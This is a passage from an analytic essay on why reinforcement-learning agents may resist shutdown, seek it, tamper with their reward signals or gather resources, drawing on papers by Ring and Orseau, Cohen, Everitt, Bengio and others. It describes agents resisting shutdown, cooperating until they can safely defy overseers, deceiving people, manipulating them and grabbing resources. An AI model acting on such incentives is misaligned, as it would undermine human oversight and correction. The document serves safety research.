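Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies that the shutdown risk, the cost and the reward per step would all change over time. He imagines an AI system that gradually builds its own industry in space. As it came to depend less on people, the risk of shutdown would fall without any confrontation, whereas an early conflict would cut off supplies it still needed. He also doubts that a one-time cost would cleanly remove the risk. The scenario is speculative and his argument is qualitative, but his objection to treating these quantities as constant applies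 well beyond this scenario.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step disappears by itself after 20 steps. Carrying on is then worth 83.5, compared with 50.25 if the risk is permanent, and the most reward worth giving up to avoid shutdown falls from 48.75 to about 15.5.

On the other hand, if avoiding shutdown will later require giving up less reward, it can be best for the agent to cooperate first and act later. If removing a constant 1 per cent risk of shutdown means giving up 60 units of reward now but none in ten steps' time, acting now is worth 39, never acting is worth 50.25, and waiting ten steps before acting is worth about 90. Cooperation during those ten steps would therefore be poor evidence that the agent had no incentive to act later.

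Saklakov's fixed probability also treats a person's decision to shut the agent down as pure chance. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, compare this kind of shutdown to a lightning strike. If the chance of shutdown is unrelated to whether the robot's plan is good, a robot that waits for the person's decision will sometimes carry out the plan and sometimes be switched off. Its expected return then can't be higher than the better of what it would get by always carrying out the plan or always switching off. Waiting can be better than both if the robot is trying to serve the person and treats the decision as information about what that person wants.

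### From one model to almost all reward functions

Saklakov also makes the much broader claim that, for almost all reward functions, the optimal policy avoids or prevents shutdown. He writes that the exceptions have "measure zero", meaning a reward function drawn at random would have no chance of being one of them. One footnote credits this result to *The Off-Switch Game*, and another credits it to Turner and colleagues in nearly the same words.

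Both attributions are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that is unsure how much a person values a proposed action, and they find conditions under which it has a reason to leave its off switch working. They don't sample reward functions to see how many favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a result about many reward functions, but it concerns "most" of them, in environments with certain symmetries. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates their shutdown result as a comparison that holds in most cases, which leaves room for many exceptions.

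Saklakov's figures also conflict with the broad claim. In four of the six scenarios he tabulates, confrontation lowers expected return. He labels one of these four "indifferent", although confrontation would reduce the agent's expected return of 1.33 by 0.33.

He also excludes any reward function that makes being off worth more than running, because he considers it unnatural. But Mountain-Car's usual penalty for every step would make being off worth more if the agent could shut down early and receive 0 from then on.

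## Why the zero point of the reward scale matters

Moving the zero point of the reward scale can change what an agent does, even if nothing else about the task changes. In Mountain-Car, each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the top, so the agent gets there as quickly as it can. If each step gave +1 instead, it would put off reaching the top for as long as it could.

To see what decides between staying on and shutting down, let z be the reward per step for being off. An agent that receives r for T steps and z at every step afterwards has the return

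G = z/(1 − γ) + (r − z)(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

The first term is the return the agent would get if it were off from the start, and only the second term depends on T. Running for longer raises the return when r is greater than z and lowers it when r is less than z. The usual model of shutdown sets z to 0 (some theorems discussed later allow other values), so whether running for longer raises or lowers the return depends on the sign of r.

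### Adding a constant to every reward

If a designer adds the same number c to every reward in a task that never ends, the return of every policy rises by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

If the agent shuts down after T steps and receives 0 from then on, it collects the constant only while it runs. Its return rises by

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

This still makes no difference if T is the same under every policy. But if the agent can influence T, a positive c favours policies that run for longer, and a negative c favours policies that stop sooner.

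The table shows the effect on the earlier choice between A (10 per step for 5 steps, then off) and B (1 per step forever), with γ = 0.99.

| Constant added while running | A's reward per step | B's reward per step | Return from A | Return from B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11 | 2 | 53.9 | 200 | B |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 49.0 | 100 | B |
| −0.6 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 46.1 | 40 | A |
| −2 | 8 | −1 | 39.2 | −100 | A |

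The choice flips at c ≈ −0.54, when B's reward is still positive. A shift can also reverse the choice of a less patient agent. At γ = 0.9, A returns 41 and B returns 10, so A is better. Adding 6 to every running step raises A's return to 65.5 and B's to 70, which makes B better.

The choice flips only because the rewards after shutdown stay at zero. If the designer also subtracted 0.6 from each of those, A's return would be 49 − 60 = −11 and B's would be 40, so B's would be higher by 51, the same margin as before the shift.

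### Death as missing probability

A designer can set the reward for being off without stating it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find that this reward is implicitly zero in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a fully general reinforcement learner. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could generate. It gives more initial weight to simpler environments and updates the weights as percepts arrive. No computer could carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI serves only as a theoretical ideal.

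Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Probabilities with this shortfall form a semimeasure. Martin and his co-authors interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If AIXI gives one possible percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability that no percept arrives. AIXI needs the latest percept to work out its next action, so if none arrives it can never act again.

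Their Theorem 5 proves that, for an agent that maximises expected return, this kind of death is equivalent to a terminal state with a reward of 0. They take any environment with missing probability and build a second one by adding a "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it occurs. The probability of this percept equals the missing probability. The steps after death add nothing to the expected return in either environment, because they don't exist in the first and have a reward of 0 in the second. Every policy therefore has the same expected return in both.

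So AIXI behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 forever, although that number appears nowhere in its design. Martin and colleagues also conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it, let alone in a form its designers could recognise. Failing to find a concept of shutdown inside an agent would therefore be weak evidence that it won't avoid shutdown.

Two further theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero expected return, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

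- **Theorem 7.** If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. That action is worth 0, and some other action must be worth more.
- **Theorem 8.** If rewards are always negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. That action is worth 0, and every action that keeps the agent running is worth less.

Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus turns death from the worst outcome into the best. The theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate. To work out how much reward an agent would give up to reduce a small risk of death, we still need a calculation like the one in the previous section.

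### Survival as misleading evidence

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death, and its estimate tends to fall as it survives. Theorem 10 compares the true, risky environment with a "safe" version, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up so that they sum to 1. The safe version gives every percept at least as high a probability as the risky version does, so no percept can raise the agent's belief in the risky version relative to the safe one. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from it.

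Suppose an agent initially gives equal probability to two environments, which differ only in that one carries a 10 per cent risk of death per step. After surviving 10 steps, it gives the risky environment a probability of about 26 per cent, and after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent, even if it is actually in the risky environment.

Theorem 11 shows that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, whatever the true risk. The estimate for other actions need not decrease. If AIXI never walks off a cliff, its experience is consistent with the fall being either deadly or harmless, so it can keep treating the fall as deadly.

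This matters for the earlier argument about giving up reward to remove a shutdown risk, which assumed that the agent knows the risk. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the agent with two candidate environments is so confident of being safe after 43 steps that giving up even one step's reward to remove the risk permanently would lower its expected return. If the risk is real, only about one agent in a hundred survives long enough to underestimate it this badly.

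### A grid with two exits

An agent's behaviour can range from seeking death to avoiding it, depending on how rewarding it is to keep running compared with stopping. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a standard example. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right corner is an exit that gives a reward of +1, and the square just below it is an exit that gives −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every other square gives the same reward R per step, and the chapter sums rewards without discounting.

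| Reward per step (R) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head straight for the nearest exit, even the one that pays −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the other |
| −0.04 | Take a longer route where the short one is risky |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means walking into a wall many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

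Other policies are optimal in the gaps between these ranges. Gao (2021) observes in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that, on the same grid, the policy becomes more conservative as conditions improve.

The most abrupt change comes at zero. With R = −0.001, the agent is very careful but still makes its way to the +1 exit. With R = +0.001, it never leaves. The +1 exit still gives the same reward, but taking it would end the run, and the agent's total reward grows without limit if it stays.

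Discounting changes this last threshold. Staying forever is worth R/(1 − γ), and the better exit gives a single reward of 1, so the agent stays only if R is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the agent leaves if the reward per step is 0.005, because staying is worth only 0.5 in total, but stays if it is 0.02, because staying is then worth 2. An agent that gets a positive reward at every step may therefore still choose an ending that gives a large enough reward.

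### Survival bias in imitation learning

Engineers have run into the same problem in trained systems. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that both are usually combined with an unstated reward of 0 once the episode ends. The first formula therefore favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, whatever the expert did.

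If an agent imitates so well that the classifier can only guess, then D = 0.5. With base-10 logarithms, the agent receives about +0.3 per step under the first formula and −0.3 under the second. Although its imitation is perfect, it could still raise its return by changing the length of the episode.

Kostrikov and his co-authors illustrate this with three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. An agent could instead go from start to middle, back to start, to middle again and then to the goal. The expert never makes the backward move, so the reward for that move is close to 0. The step from start to middle gives a reward of about 0.3, and the step to the goal gives about 0.477. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the route with the loop has a return of 1.06. With these rewards held fixed, looping forever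 would have a return of about 15. The expert's route has a higher return than the single loop only if γ is below about 0.73.

Their first experiment used Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose own reward includes a bonus for each step it survives. They replaced the trained classifier with one that gave D = 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the demonstrated actions. Part of the apparent success of imitation on such tasks may therefore come from the built-in reward for lasting longer.

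The same formula failed on tasks that call for speed. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, or push one block up against another. With the always-positive reward and 600 demonstrations given by people in virtual reality, the agent completely failed to learn the demonstrated behaviour.

A reward formula that allows both signs doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kostrikov and colleagues describe one, log D − log(1 − D), which is negative whenever D is below 0.5. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

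They correct this by learning the reward for having finished. They add a marker to each state's description to show whether the episode is over, and they extend both the expert's and the agent's records with the terminal state. The classifier then scores that state, like any other, by how much it resembles the expert's behaviour. Being finished therefore earns a relatively high reward if the expert finishes quickly, but ending early earns a low one if the expert keeps going. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

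These experiments show that the zero point can change what trained agents do, and that designers can set it without meaning to when they choose a reward formula. They don't show agents resisting people, because nobody tried to switch the agents off. The episodes ended when the agent fell over or finished its task.

### Making running slightly unpleasant

An obvious remedy is to subtract enough from every running reward that staying on no longer gives a higher return than stopping. In the grid, a small penalty per step seems to work well. At R = −0.04, the agent goes to the good exit and does not linger.

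A small penalty per step removes the agent's incentive to keep running after the task, but the agent still has a reason to survive until it finishes. An agent that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps at −0.04 has a total of 0.6. If somebody could switch it off at the start, with a reward of 0 from then on, it would lose that 0.6, and by the earlier argument it would give up some reward to prevent this. If the penalties add up to more than the final reward, this incentive disappears too, but then the agent prefers shutdown to doing the task. At −0.04 per step, an agent with 30 steps of work ahead of it and a reward of 1 at the end would do better to switch off immediately, because the penalties would total 1.2.

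Only an exact balance makes the agent indifferent to when it stops, and any small change in either reward upsets it.

An agent that prefers to be off but can't switch itself off has a reason to make people do it, as Thornley's theorem implies. Suppose running gives a reward of −0.1 per step, γ is 0.99 and people switch the agent off with probability 1 per cent at each step. Behaving well then has an expected return of about −5.0. If causing trouble makes people switch the agent off after one step, its return is −0.1, so a penalty for trouble would have to exceed 4.9 to deter it. Serious trouble may also bring a higher return than minor trouble. If a minor nuisance raises the risk of shutdown only to 10 per cent per step, its expected return is about −0.9, so the agent would do better to cause trouble serious enough that people switch it off immediately.

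### The case for agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) try to make use of such agents' desire to be off. They propose AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown, with barriers that keep them from reaching it too easily. In one example, designers who worry that a system might learn to hack lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled code-breaker could open, and offer access to the button in return for completed work. The system has to do the work unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off.

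They claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as computing use falling below a threshold, and train an agent by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button.

The second concerns what an agent does after it succeeds. An agent with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it can always raise the probability a little by making more or by checking again. Goldstein and Robinson call this "entrenchment" and argue that the agent could keep consuming resources until it competes with people for them. An agent whose goal is to shut down can't do this once it has succeeded. It could still try to disempower people first to make sure that it can shut down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this would usually be riskier for the agent than simply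 trying to shut down.

The third benefit is that the goal acts as a tripwire, so a dangerous new ability leads to a shutdown instead of an attack. Martin and colleagues had suggested something similar based on Theorem 8, namely that an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, without its designers having to specify or enforce a shutdown condition. They added that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

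The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that a shutdown-seeking system will manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might, and that it might also annoy or frighten them into doing so. In their example, a system meant to produce cute pictures of animals makes disturbing ones instead. They argue that people would then switch it off, learn from the failure and design a better environment for the next version. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", in which people cut the system's computing power until it can do almost nothing, and only later switch it off completely. The system would then reach shutdown more slowly by misbehaving than by doing the work.

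Whether this answer succeeds depends on how much harm the first failure does. If the system only shows people disturbing pictures, they have plenty of time to try again. But a slow shutdown deters only a system that can't force a fast one, and a system capable of serious damage might make switching it off at once the only safe option. Goldstein and Robinson reply that critics would have to show that no suitable environment is possible, though they accept that there may be none for superintelligent systems. However, anyone who wanted to deploy such a system would need evidence that its particular environment worked. The proposal is a philosophical argument, and they report no experiments with it.

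They also discuss how training could produce the wrong goal. An agent that learned to value pressing the button, rather than the shutdown that follows, would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. One that wanted to shut down as many times as possible would need someone to restart it. One that regarded every copy of itself as itself might try to destroy them all, along with much else. And an agent that had the intended goal might resist any attempt to replace it, because a new goal would make its shutdown less likely.

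A separate problem is that a system that finds an early way to shut down does no more useful work. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test how well a development process works, and then using the same process to build systems with other goals for deployment. They acknowledge that the deployed systems would not have the tripwire.

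## Agents that control their own reward signal

An agent that maximises reward could secure the reward signal without doing the task the signal stands for, like Goldstein and Robinson's agent that keeps pressing a disconnected shutdown button. Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines reward as a signal among the agent's perceptions. The agent's goal is to receive as much of it as possible, and the definition doesn't specify what causes the signal. Sutton and Barto assume that the agent can't change this cause at will. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the computer storing a general-purpose AI system's reward is part of the world the system acts on. An agent able to overwrite the stored number could give itself the highest reward at every step, whether or not it did its task.

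Researchers call this reward tampering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program interfering with the sensor that counts its score. The CoastRunners boat collected points that the game awarded and did not alter the scoring system, so its behaviour was not reward tampering.

### Whether the agent would sit idle

One might expect an agent that had set its reward to the maximum to do nothing else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode. The rats became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep.

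An agent that maximises return would give up some immediate reward to maintain itself if it discounted future reward slowly enough. Suppose pressing a lever gives a reward of 1 per step. One agent presses the lever at every step and breaks down after 50 steps. Another spends every tenth step on maintenance, for no reward, and runs forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first agent's return is 39.5 and the second's is 90.4. At γ = 0.9, neglecting maintenance is slightly better, with a return of 9.95 against 9.41.

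A program that has changed a number in memory doesn't have to keep pressing a lever. Its reward arrives whatever it does, so its actions differ only in how they affect the chance that the reward continues. It therefore gives up much less reward by protecting itself. In the earlier calculation with a 1 per cent shutdown risk, an agent with γ = 0.9 lowered its return by removing the risk, because doing so used up a rewarded step. If the reward keeps arriving during that step, removing the risk raises its return from 9.17 to 10. When protection takes away no reward, it raises the return for any γ above 0.

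Sitting idle is optimal only if no available action would make the reward last longer. The agent would then be indifferent between sitting idle and taking any action that didn't affect its reward.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this kind of control with a "delusion box", a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent, a variant of AIXI, writes this program. Each of its actions combines an instruction for the box with an action in the outside world. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arrive as part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace each reward with 1. The agent counts all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead, though Ring and Orseau say the argument also works with other ways of weighting the future.

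The agent has to learn from experience whether its world contains a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the reward per step it expects in a world with a box if it doesn't use the box.

- Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it yields 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't.
- Not using the box is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The final 1 generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box.

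The agent therefore uses the box once P > 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If ordinary behaviour earns nothing, the agent has to be more than 50 per cent sure that the box exists. If ordinary behaviour earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 67 per cent, and at 0.9 it is 91 per cent. If ordinary behaviour already earns the maximum of 1 per step, no probability is high enough. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

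The condition guarantees that the agent will use the box, but the agent may start using it before the condition is met. If ordinary behaviour earned r̄ with or without a box, P > r̄ would be enough for the agent to use the box, even if a failed attempt earned nothing.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking an observable goal, or one trying to predict its observations, would also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use it constantly, because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

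### When the agent's code can change

So far, an agent using the box has had nothing to fear, because nothing could end its run. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the world, where other things can alter it. They then compare the reinforcement learner with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. They argue that the two are equivalent in a simple case:

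1. The agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box give a reward of 0.
2. While the original program runs, it acts optimally, so it makes the box give a reward of 1.
3. The reward is therefore 1 when the code is intact and 0 when it isn't, which matches the survival agent's score.
4. Both agents look the same number of steps ahead, so every plan has the same value for both, and the same plans are optimal.

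For example, if a plan keeps the original code running for 70 of the next 100 steps, both agents give it a value of 70, so the reinforcement learner doesn't need a separate goal of surviving.

The equivalence holds only if the box is always available, using it carries no penalty, and the simpleton gives a reward of 0. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced, and if it gave a reward of 0.9, the agent would lose only 0.1 for each step after replacement. The simpleton's reward therefore has the same role here as the reward for being off has in the shutdown argument.

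The agent must also be able to observe its environment. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the box fakes the reward but lets other information through, so the agent can watch for threats. To benefit from the box, agents that seek a goal or try to predict their observations have to fake those observations, which may stop them noticing danger.

The result also applies only to an optimal agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour but don't prove it, and they call their claims "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than more rigorous theorems and proofs. "Survival" here means keeping the original code, so even an upgrade counts as death for the survival agent. Survival need not involve violence. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent looking for a safe place to use its box could hide, negotiate or eliminate threats.

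### How an agent could discover that it can tamper

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect a box exists. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) addresses how an agent would come to suspect this and what it would do next. Cohen restates and defends the paper's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

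Cohen and Hutter give an example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. An agent gets its reward through a camera pointed at a number that is meant to show how well things are going. Everything it has seen so far fits two hypotheses: its reward depends on how well things are going, or it depends only on what the camera sees. The agent could test this by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the camera hypothesis is right.

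The table lists the six assumptions and the part each plays in the argument. The last column lists cases, mostly from Cohen's essay, in which each might fail.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | What it contributes | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | The agent thinks of the camera hypothesis | An agent that plays chess well without considering where its reward comes from |
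| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It runs a test if the answer is worth enough | An agent whose designers keep it close to imitating people |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | It takes the hypothesis seriously enough to test | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards |
| 4. Testing costs little | The test is worth running | An agent with a short horizon |
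| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out a way to interfere, one probably exists | It can gain control of the signal | An agent sealed in a room with its operator during each episode |
| 6. It usually beats a less capable opponent if winning is possible | It can keep control if people try to stop it | An agent that isn't capable enough |

If the test works, the agent gains by making sure that the camera keeps recording a 1. Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that it would never stop trying to make this more likely, because it could always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or people. It would therefore compete with people for energy, though this leaves open how much energy such small reductions in risk would justify.

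Switching the agent off might not solve the problem. Cohen argues that the agent could first set up another program solely to protect the signal, and that this program would keep running after people switched the agent off. In this scenario, the signal and whatever guards it would last, whereas the survival agent's only aim is to preserve its own code.

### How strong a bias would prevent the test

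The third of the six assumptions is the most contestable. Both hypotheses fit the agent's past rewards, so whether it takes the camera hypothesis seriously depends on its initial bias. That bias comes from how the agent was built and trained, so we can't infer it from a general argument about maximising reward.

A short calculation shows how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step from honest work, and a test takes one step. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent earns 1 at that step and every later one, a gain of 0.1/(1 − γ) over honest work. If it is false, the agent loses 0.9 once and goes back to work, and nobody reacts. Let ε be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis. The test is worth running if

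ε × 0.1/(1 − γ) > (1 − ε) × 0.9.

| γ | Probability above which the test is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 per cent |
| 0.9 | 47 per cent |
| 0.99 | 8.3 per cent |
| 0.999 | 0.9 per cent |

A patient agent therefore runs the test even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is very unlikely. Ring and Orseau's threshold for the same honest reward was 91 per cent because it left out the option of trying the box once and stopping if it failed. A short horizon undermines the fourth assumption because an agent with γ = 0.9 would have to be nearly 50 per cent sure before losing a single step was worth it.

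Cohen accepts that the third assumption probably fails for an agent that has only played chess. Such an agent can explain its rewards with a world that contains only a chessboard, whereas the alternative explanation needs a computer that simulates the game and a memory cell that records the result. He argues that an agent doing useful work in the real world already has to model computers and people, so the second explanation adds little to its model. In his view, ruling that explanation out in advance would be dogmatic and would probably make the agent less competent in general. This makes it unlikely that the agent would ignore the explanation entirely, but doesn't show that it would give it a probability of 8 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

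Cohen gives the second assumption the highest chance of failing. In estimates he deliberately biased towards optimism, he gives a 40 per cent chance that it fails in at least 40 per cent of the very advanced agents that incautious developers run, and a 25 per cent chance that the third fails in at least 35 per cent of them. All six assumptions matter less if trained systems don't try to maximise reward, an objection Cohen discusses under the first assumption.

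### Capped and uncapped signals

Ring and Orseau cap the reward at 1, as does the camera example, so an agent already receiving 1 can do better only by making the reward last longer. If it could store any number as its reward, it could also do better by storing a larger one.

Suppose the agent writes the number N into memory and receives it as reward at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, its expected return is 50.25N. Removing the risk completely would raise this to 100N, while writing 2N instead would raise it to 100.5N. The agent can keep doubling the number even after it has no risk left to remove. Each extra binary digit of storage roughly doubles the largest whole number that the memory can hold, so extra memory could be worth more to the agent than extra protection.

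Without a cap on reward, the agent might also accept being switched off early. Suppose writing a large number would make people switch the agent off five steps later, but they would never notice it writing 1. At γ = 0.99, writing any number above about 20 would give a higher return than writing 1 forever. With a cap of 1, the agent would write 1 and go unnoticed.

Duration still matters when the reward has no cap, because an agent that could have both a larger reward and a longer run would take both. It matters even more if the reward can grow over time. Suppose the reward starts at 1 and the agent can raise it by 1 per cent per step. At γ = 0.99, the expected return is about 99 with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step and 10,000 without it. Removing the risk multiplies the return by about 100, compared with about 2 for a constant reward, because much more of the total comes from the distant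 future.

If the reward grows by more than about 1.01 per cent per step, the discounted return without shutdown risk is infinite, so it is no longer useful for comparing policies. If there is no largest number the agent can write as its reward, no policy is optimal, because the agent could always do better by writing a larger one. Real memory is finite, but an agent might be able to add more. Whether that raises its reward depends on how its software reads the memory and whether the agent can change that software too.

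### Judging the future by the current reward function

These arguments concern agents that maximise whatever reward they later receive. Everitt and colleagues contrast these agents with ones that judge possible futures by their current reward function, a design they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

Let Rₜ be the reward function in place at step t, and sₜ the state at that step. At step k, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

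- **Reward later received:** Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …
- **Current reward function:** Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for cleaning and can install a new reward function that gives 10 per step for doing nothing. The table gives the value of each option at γ = 0.99.

| What happens next | Judged by reward later received | Judged by current reward function |
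|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps cleaning | 100 | 100 |
| The robot installs the new function and stops cleaning | 1,000 | 0 |
| Somebody switches the robot off | 0 | 0 |

The robot that judges the future by its current reward function has no incentive to install the new one, because a future without cleaning is worth nothing by the current function. But it still has an incentive to avoid shutdown, since it can't clean once it is off.

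Everitt and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake when the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the function by standing on certain squares. An agent that maximises the reward it later receives changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

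An agent that uses its current reward function may still resist correction. If it takes into account that a new function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and collects rocks. This gives the agent another reason to protect itself, since it now guards its reward function as well as its ability to act. If it instead plans as though it would follow its current function forever, it doesn't tamper, but walks past the user, receives the correction and then collects diamonds as the designers intended.

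These results require that the reward function not affect the world directly, as it might if other people read it to decide whether to trust the agent. It must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function will be in place later. For the agent that plans for changes, the reward function must also give the agent no information about how the world will change. Everitt and his co-authors derive their results from diagrams of cause and effect, which can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists. They leave building and testing practical versions to future work.

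An agent can also give false information to a fixed reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. The delusion box is another example. One remedy Everitt and colleagues propose is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, but this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Cohen objects that the remedy requires a known environment, and therefore a perfect model of the world, which nobody can write by hand. Everitt and colleagues claim that it can also work in an unknown environment if observations sometimes show whether the agent is making progress.

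### Tampering as an argument against building agents

Bengio and colleagues cite reward tampering in their case against building highly capable agents. They compare a trained agent to a bear cub that behaves well in return for fish. As an adult, the bear is strong enough to take the fish from its trainer. Likewise, an AI system that understood its own training might realise that every past success put a high number in a particular memory location. By writing that number itself, it could get the maximum reward at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked.

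They cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the claim that tampering is optimal, but Cohen co-wrote both papers, so the later one isn't independent support. They add that, to keep its reward, the system would need electricity, replacement parts and protection from anyone who might switch it off, which could lead it to seek control over much of the economy. If people would stop it when they discovered the tampering, it would do better to hide its plans until they could no longer stop it. Even before it tampered, it would therefore have reasons to preserve itself and deceive people.

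Bengio and his co-authors call the resulting takeover scenario speculative. They also acknowledge that a system that had never tampered during training would need a deep understanding of computing to predict that tampering would work. The evidence they cite from existing systems concerns weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios. They also argue that self-preservation would help an agent with almost any other goal, so their case doesn't rest on tampering alone. They propose instead building "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals.

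They suggest that a system could gain so much from tampering that it might pursue ordinary reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion. With a capped signal, the gain depends on how much reward honest work earns. Suppose the cap is 1, γ is 0.99 and honest work earns 0.9 per step with no risk of shutdown. Honest work is then worth 90 in discounted reward, and permanent control of the signal is worth 100. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, the system gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If honest work earns just 0.1 per step, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. A shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step during honest work lowers these thresholds to about 45 and 5 per cent. Without a cap, a large enough reward would make even a tiny chance of success worth taking.

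## Why resources raise expected return

Resources are anything an agent can hold and use later, such as energy, money, materials or computing power. An agent needs electricity and spare parts whether it earns its reward by doing its intended task or controls its own reward signal. Resources can raise expected return by making the reward larger, making it last longer, or making it less likely to be cut off.

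Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 per step and wears out after 50 steps. At each step it has a 1 per cent risk of an accident that stops it for good. With γ = 0.99, its expected return is 31.9.

| What the robot acquires | Effect | Expected return | Does it help if 1 is the maximum reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 31.9 | – |
| A second brush | It earns 2 per step | 63.7 | No |
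| Spare parts | It lasts 100 steps | 43.5 | Yes |
| A safety rail | It has no accidents | 39.5 | Yes |
| All three | All of the above | 126.8 | Only the parts and the rail |

Bought separately, the three items would add 31.9, 11.7 and 7.6 to the return, or about 51 in total. Together they add 95, because a larger reward adds more to the return when it lasts longer. If the reward cannot exceed 1, the second brush is useless, but the spare parts and the rail together still double the return to 63.4.

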